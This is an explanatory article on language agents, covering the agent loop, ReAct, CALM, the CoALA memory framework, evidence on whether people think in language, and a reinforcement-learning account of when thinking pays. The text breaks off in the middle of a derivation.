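# Language agents: why combining language, reasoning and action is thought to lead to more general AI

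## What a language agent is and what is claimed for it

A language agent is an AI system that uses a language model to reason in words, acts on something outside itself, reads the result and continues from there. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which can then write, answer questions and plan. The first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses a huge body of text. On its own, a language model only produces text. In an agent, that text can run a program, query a database, click a button on a website or move a robot arm.

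The computer scientist Yu Su suggested the name "language agent". AI textbooks had described agents for decades, but Su argued in *Language agents* (2023) that the new ones differed from all earlier ones because they used language both to think and to communicate. Other names are also in use, such as "agentic LLMs" (large language models) in the university textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). From the start, the name "language agent" came with the larger claim that combining language, reasoning and action is a step towards more general AI.

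### One task, step by step

Su gives the example of a user asking a personal assistant how their weekly average sleep time has changed over the past six months. Su describes an agent that fetches the raw sleep data from a database with a query in SQL (the standard language for databases), writes and runs a short Python program to compute the averages, and draws a chart with more code or in Excel to make the trend easier to see. The agent also moves the data from one tool to the next, which a person previously had to do.

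In one possible run, the model receives the user's question and a list of tools. It first writes a thought, which is text for its own use, such as "The records are probably in a table about sleep, so I should find out which tables exist." Then it writes an action, a database query. The database returns an observation, a list of table names. The model reads the list, writes another thought, sends a second query and gets back six months of nightly records. Suppose two weeks are missing because the user's watch was broken. A script that didn't allow for missing data would count those nights as zero hours of sleep. The model can note the gap in its next thought, write a program that skips the two weeks, and mention the gap in its answer.

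*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or a final message to the user. The harness runs each tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model outputs a final message.

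Codex sends each query independently, so every new prompt repeats the whole history, including the model's earlier reasoning and all the tool output. This text is the context, everything the model can read at a given moment. It grows with each step, and a single request may involve hundreds of tool calls, so it can exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can handle in one query. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far.

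The loop can also be described formally. The agent's policy, π(a | c), is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next action a in the context c. In a language agent, the model supplies the policy. An ordinary agent picks from a set A of actions on its environment, which is whatever it acts on and receives observations from (here, the database and the program that runs the code). In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and his co-authors enlarged that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from A can change the environment and brings back an observation. A thought from L brings back no observation and changes only the context. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on 3D printing, writes this step as the old context plus the thought. Because the policy depends on c, the thought still shifts the probabilities of the next action.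 For example, the sentence about the missing weeks changes the program that the model writes next, although it alters no record in the database.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the field, add the environment and the user or institution that delegates the task, and treat any experiment as measuring all four together. The practical reason is that parts of the system other than the model can affect the results. SWE-agent, a coding agent, gives a model commands and feedback suited to it for navigating, editing and testing code, and its designers found that these choices materially changed the model's results. A better agent score alone is therefore not evidence that the agent's model reasons better.

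### Rules, trial and error, and reasoning

In his Princeton dissertation, *Language Agents*, Yao (2024) sorts agents by where their behaviour comes from. Programmers write rule-based agents by hand; his examples include the chess computer Deep Blue and the 1960s chat program ELIZA. Learning-based agents, such as the Go program AlphaGo, train on data from their own domain, typically by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Language agents reason in order to act, and they draw on knowledge from pretraining. In his thesis defence slides, Yao says the older approaches require millions of lines of rules from domain experts, or millions of training iterations under specialists in reinforcement learning. Agents built either way are hard to adapt to other tasks.

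His main illustration is the text adventure game. In Zork I, the player reads a description of a room and types a command. The game recognises 697 words, which makes more than 200 billion possible four-word commands. Nearly all of them are nonsense, so an agent that types at random will almost never enter a valid one. Rule-based agents relied on handwritten rules, such as typing "turn on lantern" if the text mentions both a lantern and the dark. Researchers who used reinforcement learning made the task easier by having the game supply a list of valid commands at every step. Neither method gives an agent knowledge it could use in a different game.

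Yao and his colleagues tried to supply that knowledge with a language model. For their system, CALM, they took GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained it further on records of people playing. GPT-2 proposed a short list of sensible commands, and a reinforcement-learning agent learned to choose among them. On 28 games that were not in GPT-2's training data, the system's average normalised score was 9.4%, against 5.6% for the best earlier agent that played without the handicap. CALM scored 6.8% without pretraining. Knowledge from text therefore helped, but the full system still earned less than a tenth of the available points on average.

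A follow-up experiment shaped Yao's definition of a language agent. He and his colleagues replaced every observation and command given to the reinforcement-learning agent with a hash, a meaningless string that changes completely when a single word of the text changes. The agent's score across 12 games rose slightly, from 21% to 25%. Yao concluded that the agent had been memorising the game, using sentences only to tell situations apart, and had learned nothing from their meaning. The experiment covered only 12 games and one agent design, but it shows that an agent can read and write text without using what the text means. Yao therefore defines a language agent as one that reasons in natural language between observation and action. The observations themselves may be pictures, if another model turns them into captions.

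The three categories are more distinct in the dissertation than in later systems, many of which combine reasoning with a lot of trial and error. In his blog post *The Second Half*, Yao (2025) divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, meaning what the agent already knows or favours before it trains on a task. He argues that researchers spent decades on algorithms when the missing piece was the priors, which language pretraining turned out to provide. On this account, trial and error still matters a great deal, but the agent begins it with priors from pretraining.

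### What language does in the system

Language does three different jobs in such an agent, and it is easy to credit one of them with the work of another.

It carries knowledge. Nobody has to teach the sleep agent SQL for this question, or tell it that a run of zero-hour nights probably means missing data, because pretraining has stored such knowledge in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Su compares the weights to a person's long-term memory.

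Language is also the medium of reasoning. The model's thoughts, the query results and the user's question are all in the same context, which Su likens to working memory, so the model can relate them to one another. Finally, language is a means of communication. The user states a goal in a sentence, and the agent can report back, ask a question or hand part of the work to another agent. Su thinks that using language for thought and communication also allows tool use to grow, because agents were starting to work out for themselves when and how to use a tool, whereas engineers used to connect each one by hand.

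A system can use language for some of these jobs and not others. In CALM, GPT-2 supplied knowledge but wrote no thoughts. An ordinary chatbot has the knowledge, communicates fluently and may also reason, but it acts on nothing outside the conversation. Definitions also differ on which job counts. Su's requires both thought and communication, while Yao's requires only thought. *Language Agents* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial that Yao co-wrote, starts from the ability to follow instructions in language. When someone reports that language made an agent better, it therefore helps to know which job the experiment varied.

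All three jobs depend on linking words to the environment, which researchers call grounding. An agent asked about "sleep time", for example, has to find the right column of the right table. Su considers grounding a central difficulty for language agents, because the same words mean somewhat different things in each database, website or room.

### The argument for more general AI

In this debate, a more general system handles a wider range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, with less training for each. AlphaGo beat the best human Go players but is hardly general by this measure. The sleep agent would be more general than a sleep-tracking app if the same model, without further training, could also sort out a month of expense receipts or find a bug in a program. "More general" doesn't imply human-level ability or reliability, and an agent may be able to attempt a great many tasks but fail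 at a good share of them.

Neither Su nor Yao sets out the case as a formal argument. Drawn together from their writings, it runs roughly like this:

1. People combine language, reasoning and action, and much of the breadth of human intelligence comes from the combination.
2. In an artificial agent, each of these capacities makes up for a weakness in the others.
3. The combination works across many kinds of task and transfers to new ones.
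4. It therefore makes AI capabilities grow faster.

If all of this holds, work on language agents leads towards more general AI.

The comparison with people comes mostly from Su. He points out that mice learn mazes and pigs can learn a video game, but language lets humans think through events that have not happened, hold on to passing thoughts and hand knowledge down to later generations. He likens earlier AI agents, which learned one fixed task through repetition, to the other animals. The comparison gives a reason to try combining language, reasoning and action, but it is suggestive evidence at best and cannot show that machines have the same needs as people.

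The idea that language, reasoning and action make up for one another's weaknesses has more of a mechanism behind it. Pretraining supplies broad knowledge, but according to Yao, internet text prepares an agent poorly for controlling a computer or playing a video game. Reinforcement learning can train an agent for those activities, but it takes an enormous amount of practice, and what the agent learns is of little use elsewhere. Reasoning in words is supposed to connect the two by applying general knowledge to choices the agent has not met before. Acting, in turn, feeds outside facts back into the reasoning, which might otherwise drift away from them. This argument could be right even if the comparison with people is a bad one.

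As evidence of breadth, Yao points in a 2025 post to a single recipe of pretraining, scale, reasoning and acting that could by then tackle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, mouse-and-keyboard work and long-form question answering. He writes that most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea a year earlier. The list is good evidence of range but weaker evidence of transfer to new kinds of task, since a model trained on five kinds may do all five well and still fail on a sixth.

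The claim that progress will accelerate needs a separate argument, because a system could generalize to every new task and still improve at a constant pace. Yao expects acceleration because the same recipe applies to whatever test comes next. He suggests, using illustrative figures, that a researcher's specialized method might improve results on one task by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without targeting that task, and that harder tests are solved "increasingly soon". Van Duijn and colleagues add that developers have already used almost the entire internet for pretraining, and that agents that act produce new data for training the next model, so progress could become self-reinforcing.

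The proponents' claims vary in strength. Su calls the development of language agents a "necessary step towards more general artificial intelligence". This rules out every route that bypasses them, and Su supports it more with an analogy than with a case against the alternatives. It is still much weaker than claiming that language agents are sufficient, so that improving them will eventually produce general AI with nothing else added. Su also described the agents of 2023 as "very unstable" in their more advanced abilities and warned that many of his opinions were speculative. The 2024 tutorial says only that AI "may be following" the evolutionary path of biological intelligence. Yao's dissertation claims "a major step" towards general-purpose agents, which implies neither necessity nor sufficiency. In a much bolder 2025 post, he declares that reinforcement learning "finally generalizes", but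 he also observes that the world had not changed much by economic measures and apologises for not being able to explain fully why adding reasoning works.

Su's claim that this step is necessary is compatible with other steps being necessary too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls world modelling, the ability to predict what state an environment will be in next, "a crucial missing piece in the path to general agents". It cites a proof from 2025 that any agent that can generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned such a model. Zhu and Cai, who consider whether agents can take on real work, likewise call reasoning and tool use necessary but not sufficient. Better reasoning does not determine what a tool has permission to do or whether an observation is accurate. If the user's watch recorded an hour too much sleep every night, the agent could reason perfectly about the records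 and still report the wrong averages.

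## How far language agents resemble human thinking

*Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) explains the ReAct agent using the example of a person cooking. Between any two actions, the cook may use words to track progress (everything is cut, so it's time to heat the water), to change the plan (there is no salt, so soy sauce and pepper will have to do) or to notice a gap in their knowledge (how does one prepare dough?). Actions also help the cook think, as when they open the fridge to find out what they can make for dinner. The paper credits this alternating between reasoning and acting with people's ability to learn new tasks quickly and cope with unfamiliar situations, and ReAct is designed to write thoughts that serve the same purposes.

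### Inner speech and the evolutionary analogy

Psychologists call the cook's silent commentary inner speech. The ReAct paper cites Lev Vygotsky, Alexander Luria and Alan Baddeley, among others, for the idea that inner speech matters to thinking.

Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist of the 1920s and 1930s, held that inner speech starts out as conversation. A child first follows an adult's spoken instructions, later gives itself instructions aloud, and finally does so silently. Luria, who worked with him, studied how children learn to use words to make themselves move or hold back. Baddeley, a British psychologist, studied working memory, the small store that holds information while a person uses it. In his model, one part keeps words available through silent repetition, as when someone repeats a phone number until they find a pen. Another part holds images, and a central executive directs attention.

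Work by psychologists such as Vygotsky and Baddeley supports the claim that talking to oneself helps a person plan, show restraint and keep track of things. None of them held the stronger view that thought consists only of words. Vygotsky argued that thought and speech have separate origins, and Baddeley proposed a separate memory store for images.

Su more ambitiously compares earlier agents to animals and language agents to humans. He accepts that animals and infants think without language but holds that language makes thinking immensely more powerful. In *Language agents*, he also argues that because brains and language models both have limited capacity, both have probably had to form a compact internal picture of the world, brains to survive and language models to predict the next word.

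Language agents, however, developed in a different order. Animals perceived and acted long before any of them spoke, whereas a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before it takes its first action. Developers start with a text predictor and give it actions, rather than adding language to an agent that already acts, such as one that plays Atari games. Su acknowledges part of this difference. He compares pretraining to learning about the world in the third person, from what others have written, and expects that agents with bodies could learn far more efficiently from their own experience. The analogy gives little reason to expect that the steps that led to human intelligence will have the same result in a machine when they happen in a different order.

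### The parts of a mind and the parts of an agent

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) makes a more detailed comparison. It proposes a framework called CoALA, which borrows from cognitive architectures, computer programs that imitate human perception, memory and planning within one system. Soar, a well-known example, stores its knowledge of how to act as rules called productions that each pair a condition with an action. A production for a thermostat might be to turn the furnace on if the room is below 70°F and the furnace is off. On each cycle, Soar finds the productions whose conditions match the contents of its working memory, ranks their actions and carries out the best one.

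Cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI partly because people had to write so many rules in advance. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a language model can replace these rules, which are called productions. A production may turn a piece of text X into X followed by Y. A language model assigns a probability, P(Yᵢ | X), to each possible continuation Yᵢ, and the system samples one. Pretraining thus supplies a huge set of productions that nobody had to write, but they are hard to read because they take the form of billions of numbers.

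CoALA then sorts an agent's information into the four kinds of memory that Soar took from psychology. The last column shows how they apply to the sleep assistant.

| Memory | What it holds | In a language agent | In the sleep assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Whatever matters to the current decision | Information that the agent keeps between queries and draws on for each prompt | The user's question, recent thoughts and query results |
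| Episodic | Past experiences | Stored records of earlier runs | Last month's conversation with the same user |
| Semantic | Facts about the world and oneself | Stored documents and conclusions | A note that the user's watch was broken for two weeks |
| Procedural | How to do things | The model's weights and the agent's code | The ability to write SQL, and the program that runs the queries |

The framework also divides actions into external and internal ones. External actions affect a physical or digital environment, or address a person or another agent. Internal actions work on memory: retrieval copies something from long-term into working memory, reasoning uses the contents of working memory to add new information to it, and learning writes to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent retrieves and reasons to propose possible actions, evaluates them if there are several, and selects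 one. It carries out that action, takes in any observation and begins again. The sleep assistant might consider two database queries, judge which is more likely to find the right table, run that one, and on a later cycle save a note about the table's layout.

Real agents vary widely in how much of this structure they have. SayCan, a kitchen robot from 2022, chose from 551 fixed skills and had no internal actions. ReAct added reasoning but could not save anything to long-term memory. Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, writes small programs for skills such as making a stone sword, stores the ones that work and combines them into more complicated skills. The characters in Generative Agents, a simulated social world, store lists of events, draw conclusions from them such as "I like to ski now", and use those conclusions when planning their day.

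The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini hold that in agents of this last kind, the stored sentences play the roles that beliefs, desires and plans play in people, since observations revise them and they jointly lead to action. This is true only if the sentences influence what the agent does. Some evidence suggests that they can, since Yao and colleagues report that a person can correct ReAct's behaviour partway through a task by editing its thoughts. But a stored sentence can also have no effect on what an agent does, so the claim has to be checked for each agent. Even if an agent's "belief" plays the same role as a human one, it doesn't follow that it works the same way internally, or that the agent experiences anything.

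### Where the mapping is loose

Pretrained weights are the hardest part of a language agent to match to a type of human memory. Su calls them long-term memory because they hold facts, concepts and knowledge of language. Sumers and colleagues class them as procedural memory because they help determine what the agent does. Both views are reasonable, since the same weights supply the agent's facts and its habits of reasoning.

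Language agents differ seriously from people in how they update long-term memory. A person who hears that a watch was broken will often remember it the next day without trying, but a language model that reads the same sentence retains it only while it stays in the context. Su wrote in 2023 that there was no satisfactory way to write a new piece of information precisely into the weights, and Sumers and colleagues describe further training as a costly way to learn. Developers can instead attach an outside store, often a database that finds passages similar in meaning to the current text. Su considers this store qualitatively different from human long-term memory, most of which is structured and highly interconnected.

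*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) also objects that CoALA separates semantic from episodic memory by name but does not give them different rules for updating or forgetting. A fact should stand until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday should fade unless it becomes part of a pattern. An agent that treats both the same way has only one kind of memory, even if it uses the names of two kinds of human memory.

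It is also harder to say where a digital agent ends and its environment begins. Wikipedia, for example, could count as part of either the agent's semantic memory or its environment. Sumers and colleagues suggest deciding by who controls the content. The public site, which other people can change, would belong to the environment, while a private copy that only the agent can edit would belong to its memory. They also note that a digital agent can often restart a task or run many copies of itself at once. Animals can do neither, so a good way for an agent to make decisions may be quite different from how humans make them.

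Researchers nevertheless commonly use the framework to describe agents and look for gaps in their design. *Procedural Graphs* (2026), for example, observes that agents still keep most of their procedural memory implicitly in weights or scattered across prompts, skill libraries and scripts, and proposes an explicit store that an agent can search and update. Researchers can use the human comparison in this way without claiming that agents think as people do.

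### Whether people think in language

Plato called thought "a silent inner conversation of the soul with itself", and the linguist Noam Chomsky wrote that a severe deficit of language would mean a severe deficit of thought. Both remarks appear in a 2024 New York Times article about the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, who liked Chomsky's idea when she heard it in his class but was puzzled by the lack of evidence.

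*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research that mostly goes against the idea that thought depends on language. It starts with the brain's language network, a connected set of areas in the left hemisphere. Researchers locate this network by using functional MRI to compare brain activity during language processing with activity during a control task that looks or sounds similar. The network responds when people understand or produce speech, writing or sign language. It responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and to real words than to made-up ones, so it evidently handles both grammar and meaning.

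If a kind of thinking requires language, the brain's language network should be active during it. Researchers have scanned people while they did mathematics, solved logic problems, held information in memory, read computer code and worked out what someone else was thinking. The language network was mostly inactive during these tasks. Other networks were active instead, including one that responds to many kinds of demanding problem and another that responds to reasoning about people.

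The second line of evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Some people with severe aphasia have lost much of their grammar and vocabulary but can still do mathematics, reason about logic and causes, plan, find their way around, and understand what another person believes. Researchers tested these patients carefully to confirm that they had lost language itself and didn't just have trouble hearing or moving their mouths. Even a few clear cases count heavily against the claim that thought is impossible without language. Conversely, some people with genetic disorders or brain damage have largely intact language but serious difficulty reasoning.

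Adults with aphasia had language before they lost it, so they cannot show whether a mind needs language to develop. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore turn to deaf children who had little or no language, sometimes for years, because their hearing parents did not know a sign language. These children suffered harm, including delays in some kinds of reasoning, but they could still learn mathematics, relate things to one another and work out chains of cause and effect.

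*Brain function in language and associated networks* studies children with autism who speak little or not at all, and its findings are less favourable. It describes these children as the closest thing to a human mind without language and reports no sign of preserved cognition in them. Some have non-verbal IQ scores in the normal range, but their comprehension of meaning never reaches normal levels. However, autism can affect much besides language, so the study cannot easily show that the missing language caused the other difficulties. The deaf children provide a better test because their lack of language had an outside cause, although it also cut them off from much of what other children are told.

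Language and thought are also not completely separate in the brain. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* tested whether people need the brain's language network to combine concepts when a task contains no words. The network took part, but people could manage without it. This suggests that language helps with this kind of thinking but is not necessary for it.

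Research on inner speech suggests the same. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan found that people who reported little inner speech did worse on a test of verbal working memory, and were slower and less accurate at judging rhymes, than people who reported a lot. They concluded that some people have no inner speech. Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the group differences but calls that conclusion unfounded. The dispute is partly about how far researchers can rely on people's descriptions of their own experience. Both tasks involve words, so the results fit Baddeley's account of silent repetition but provide little evidence about reasoning in general.

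### Language as an aid to thought

Many defenders of language make a weaker claim than Plato's. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, ask whether language merely expresses thoughts or allows people to have thoughts that they otherwise "could (or would) not have". The word "would" covers thoughts that someone might be able to form without language but hardly ever does.

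Numbers are the usual example. *Talking to Ourselves* argues that people use number words to think about exact quantities as well as to communicate them. Fedorenko and colleagues agree that a word can compress the sight of nine objects into "nine", but reply that the symbol "9" does this just as well and that mathematics doesn't engage the language network. The two positions are partly compatible, because a child could learn exact numbers with the help of words and, as an adult, calculate without them. Fedorenko and colleagues call the evidence that language helps thought, or helps it develop, complex and controversial. Their case against language being necessary for thought is much stronger than their case against it being helpful.

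*Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool* (Watumull, 2024) rejects both Fedorenko's position and the weaker one. Watumull uses "language" to mean an internal system for building structured expressions, most of which people never say aloud, and he argues that this system creates thoughts. He criticizes Fedorenko and colleagues for leaving language and thought undefined, though they give a working description of each. He also doubts that the location of brain activity can show what language is for. This is a fair objection to the evidence from scans, but a weaker one to the evidence from patients who lost words and grammar and could still reason. Because Watumull holds that logic itself reduces to language, it is hard to see what experiment could count against his view.

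This dispute leaves Su's comparison stronger on what people learn through language than on the medium in which they think. Fedorenko and colleagues call language a powerful tool for transmitting cultural knowledge, and Su makes the same point when he says that people pass knowledge down the generations. Pretraining gives a language model access to a large share of that knowledge in written form.

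The same evidence has led some critics to conclude that a language model cannot think. The blog post *The Larger Language Mistake* replies to Benjamin Riley, who made one such argument in The Verge, drawing on Fedorenko's work. But the evidence is about human brains. A language model is named for the text it trains on and produces, and training on text could give it internal processes that have little to do with language as such.

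Kyle Mahowald, Fedorenko and their colleagues draw a more useful distinction between knowing the rules and patterns of a language and using it to reason and deal with the world. They judged that language models were very good at the first and patchy at the second. They made that judgement before developers trained models to reason at length, but the distinction still applies. An agent can produce fluent thoughts without reasoning well, and its next action may not even depend on those thoughts.

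### What a resemblance can prove

Even if Fedorenko and colleagues are right that people can reason well without language, an agent might still need words because it is built differently. A person with aphasia can keep an intermediate result in parts of the brain that do not use language. But a language model by itself retains nothing from one query to the next, as Sumers and colleagues point out, so the agent has to carry what it has worked out to the next step through its context or an outside store.

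People might also think in words while agents work better with something else. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called CodeAct that expresses its actions as programs and outperforms agents that express them as ordinary text. This result fits the "language of thought" hypothesis in cognitive science, which in its modern form compares much of human thinking to writing and running programs, though it seems to count against modelling agents on inner speech. If text had worked better, the result would have fit inner speech instead. Since either result would have matched some theory of the mind, the comparison could not have tested whether resembling human thinking is what makes an agent work.

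Human psychology has inspired some successful agent designs. Liu and colleagues report strong results on multi-step puzzles for the Modular Agentic Planner, which has six language-model modules inspired by the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning. These include modules that propose actions, predict their effects and watch for errors. Useful designs also come from decision mathematics, without reference to how people play. One agent that Liu and colleagues describe follows a mathematical rule for weighing the cost of an action against the information it would bring. In a number-guessing game, it tested all the unknown digits before trying combinations, which was closer to the ideal strategy than a rival agent's play. The experiment was preliminary and covered only one game.

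Structure borrowed from human thinking can also become unnecessary. Many agent designs had one module to break a problem into parts and another to solve them, much as a methodical person might. Liu and colleagues observe that newer reasoning models can often do both on their own. Sumers and colleagues imagined a future model that keeps its whole history in one very long context, or even picks good actions without writing any thoughts. They considered this unlikely in the near future, but such a system might be very general and have almost none of the separate parts in their framework.

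The way to test whether a human-like part helps an agent is to remove it. In tests without its skill library, which is its version of procedural memory, Voyager explored and progressed less well. This result would be equally valid if the library resembled nothing in a human mind.

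## How knowledge from text and reasoning in words help an agent choose actions

The text game Zork I has more than 200 billion possible four-word commands. In its living room, the player sees a trophy case, a large rug and a wooden door that appears to be nailed shut. The best command is "move rug", which reveals a trap door. A program that combines words at random produces commands like "eat troll with egg". Most people would try the rug fairly soon, because they know that a rug can hide something and that a nailed door won't open. An agent needs some substitute for that knowledge and a way to apply it to the room it is in.

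### Suggesting commands with a language model

CALM, which paired GPT-2 with a reinforcement-learning agent, took part of this knowledge from records of people playing. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) collected 426 transcripts covering 590 games, leaving out the games they planned to test on. They trained GPT-2 to predict a player's next command from the two latest observations and the command between them. The trained model gave a high probability to commands that a person might try in a similar situation.

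When CALM plays, GPT-2 lists its 30 most probable commands. In the living room, these include "open case", "turn on lantern" and "move rug". A separate network then estimates Q(o, a), the total reward that the agent can expect if it types command a after observation o. This network learns by trial and error. After each command, it adjusts its estimate towards

r + γ max Q(o′, a′)

which is the reward r that the agent has just received, plus the value of the best command available after the new observation o′. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent mostly picks commands with a high Q but sometimes tries others.

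CALM's average score of 9.4% depended on both GPT-2's lists of commands and how the agent chose from them. An agent that picked at random from the lists scored 1.8%. When the researchers replaced GPT-2 with a simple model that counts which words follow which, the score was 5.5%, about the same as for an agent with handwritten rules. With only its ordinary pretraining and no training on the transcripts, GPT-2 wrote commands that the games could not parse.

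Shortening the list from 30 suggestions to ten also lowered the score, to 5.6%. Yao and colleagues believe this is because GPT-2's top ten were mostly simple commands such as "east", while more complicated commands such as "unlock case with key" ranked lower. They ran most of these variants only once, so small differences in score mean little, but a fall from 9.4% to 5.6% or 1.8% is large.

Two other agents, which received the list of valid commands from the game, averaged 10.8% and 13.0%. CALM scored zero on nine of the 28 games but beat both agents on eight, possibly because GPT-2 left out valid but pointless commands such as "throw egg at sword".

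CALM also learned slowly. The researchers trained its Q network from scratch on each game for a million steps. In *The Second Half*, Yao recalls that the agent needed millions of steps for a single game and did not transfer to new games, which struck him as odd because people play a new game much better straight away. The language model did transfer, since one copy of GPT-2 suggested useful actions for all 28 games without further training. But what the Q network learned about choosing among those actions applied only to the game it was trained on.

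### Whether the agents used the meaning of the text

*Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* (Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, 2021) tested whether the Q network was learning something about rugs and locked doors or only memorising which strings of text led to points. The experiment, which shaped Yao's definition of a language agent, replaced the game text with meaningless codes. It left out GPT-2 and let the network choose from the game's own list of valid commands. Normally, the network converts similar sentences into similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about one sentence partly carries over to another that differs by a word, but the codes removed this similarity.

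The codes raised the average score slightly, but not in every game. On Zork I, the agent scored 35.5 points with the codes and 39.4 with the real text, while on Pentari the codes nearly doubled its score. When the researchers added random events to the games, both versions averaged about 17%. The safest conclusion is therefore only that removing the meaning did no harm.

Another variant reduced each observation to the name of the location, such as "Living Room", and kept the commands in plain English. The average score fell from 21% to 12%. Its best scores during training were nearly as high as the ordinary agent's, but it could not reach them reliably because it could not distinguish different situations in the same room. The ordinary agent therefore needed the text of the observations, but mainly to tell situations apart.

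Meaning made more difference when the researchers moved an agent to a new game. They gave one network the extra training task of identifying a command from the observations before and after it, which required the network to retain information about what the text described. They then took the text-reading parts of several networks trained on Zork I, kept them fixed, and trained the rest on Zork III for 10,000 steps. The network with the extra task scored about 1 point out of 7, the coded version about 0.3, and the ordinary network even less. Training from scratch on Zork III for 100,000 steps gave only about 0.4. These are tiny scores on one pair of closely related games, but they suggest that an agent can rely on memory when it is trained and tested on the same game, and that it needs meaning when the game changes.

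The experiment left out GPT-2, so it doesn't show that CALM as a whole ignored meaning. Without using the text, GPT-2 could hardly have suggested "move rug" in a game it had never seen. The weaker part of CALM was the network that chose among GPT-2's suggestions. It had no knowledge from pretraining and learned only from reward.

### Adding thoughts to the possible actions

ReAct, which came two years after CALM, gives the language model the job of choosing as well as suggesting, and lets it write thoughts before it chooses. In the ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues define the context at step t as

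cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

which is the history of observations and actions so far. A thought l comes from L, the space of language that ReAct adds to the agent's ordinary actions, and it changes only the context, which becomes cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, l).

A thought can only use information already in the context and the model's weights. It can still help when the agent has to work out the right action from the history. Yao and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for a pepper shaker in a simulated kitchen. The observations show that the shaker isn't in the first sink, but an agent that writes no thoughts keeps issuing commands for a shaker that isn't there. A thought such as "The shaker isn't here, so I should look in the cabinets" puts the conclusion into the context, where it makes sensible commands more likely.

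L is unlimited, so an agent that already struggled to choose among billions of commands must now also choose among infinitely many thoughts. The ReAct paper acknowledges that learning in such a large space is hard and "requires strong language priors". Its main experiments therefore involved no trial-and-error training. The researchers gave PaLM-540B, a very large Google model, one to six examples of thoughts, actions and observations written out by a person, and left the model's weights unchanged. With two smaller PaLM models, the ReAct prompt did worse on a question-answering test than prompts that left out thoughts, actions or both, which fits the idea that the priors have to be strong.

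### The puzzle of the empty boxes

Agents often do better with thoughts than without them, even though no thought earns a reward by itself. Yao uses an example in *The Second Half* to show why this is puzzling. Suppose one of two boxes contains $1 million and the other is empty, so a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. If someone adds infinitely many empty boxes, a random choice is worth nothing. Thoughts seem to be like the extra boxes, because they give the agent more options to choose from but no reward.

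The comparison is inexact because a person who picks an empty box has used up their choice, whereas an agent that writes a thought loses only time and can still open a box afterwards. If an agent chose at random among two boxes and 998 possible thoughts, it would take 500 tries on average to open a box, and it would still have only an even chance of finding the money. With infinitely many thoughts, it would never open a box.

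Yao answers that the agent doesn't choose its thoughts at random, because pretraining already favours useful ones. He compares the agent to someone who has met these empty boxes in all kinds of games throughout their life and has learned that choosing some of them helps prepare for choosing the box with the money. In his example, a player about to enter a dungeon reasons that it is dangerous, that they need a weapon but can't see one, and that there may be one in a locked chest, so they should first go to the cabinet that holds chest 3. Each thought follows naturally from the one before, and together they narrow a vast number of possible commands to one.

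For written reasoning to help much, there must be a clue to the right action, and pretraining must make the agent likely to write a thought about it. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of two dusty boxes contains $1 million and one has fresh fingerprints on it. The agent picks the right box 90% of the time if it writes a thought about the fingerprints, and 50% of the time otherwise. If pretraining makes it write this thought half the time, its average winnings rise from $500,000 to $700,000. If the thought is one of a million equally likely ones and the agent has time for only one, its average winnings rise by just 40 cents. If there are no fingerprints or other clues, no thought can improve its choice.

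Yao adds that thoughts let an agent vary its test-time compute, the computation it uses while working on a task. It can think at length about a difficult choice and not at all about an easy one.

### A theory of when thinking pays

Yao offers his answer as an intuition. Hanna and Corrado (2025) express a similar idea mathematically in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ.

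A thought MDP adds a set of thought states T, a set of thought actions C, and a rule for how thought actions change the thought state. In a language agent, the thought state is roughly the text that the model has written for its own use. The agent's policy depends on both the environment state s and the thought state τ:

π : S × T → Δ(A ∪ C)

Here Δ means that the policy gives a probability to each option. An ordinary action leaves τ unchanged but can change s and earn a reward, whereas a thought action changes only τ and earns no reward. Either kind of action takes one step, which delays all later rewards and so discounts them further. The value v(s, τ) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that point on.

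For any fixed thought state, the policy determines how the agent behaves throughout the environment. Hanna and Corrado therefore treat the agent as containing several sub-policies, one for each thought state. Thinking switches the agent from one sub-policy to another.

They first prove that an optimal policy never thinks. Suppose that it did, and that in state s it took k thoughts before acting from a new thought state τ̃. The thoughts earn nothing and only cause delay, so

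v(s, τ) = γᵏ v(s, τ̃)

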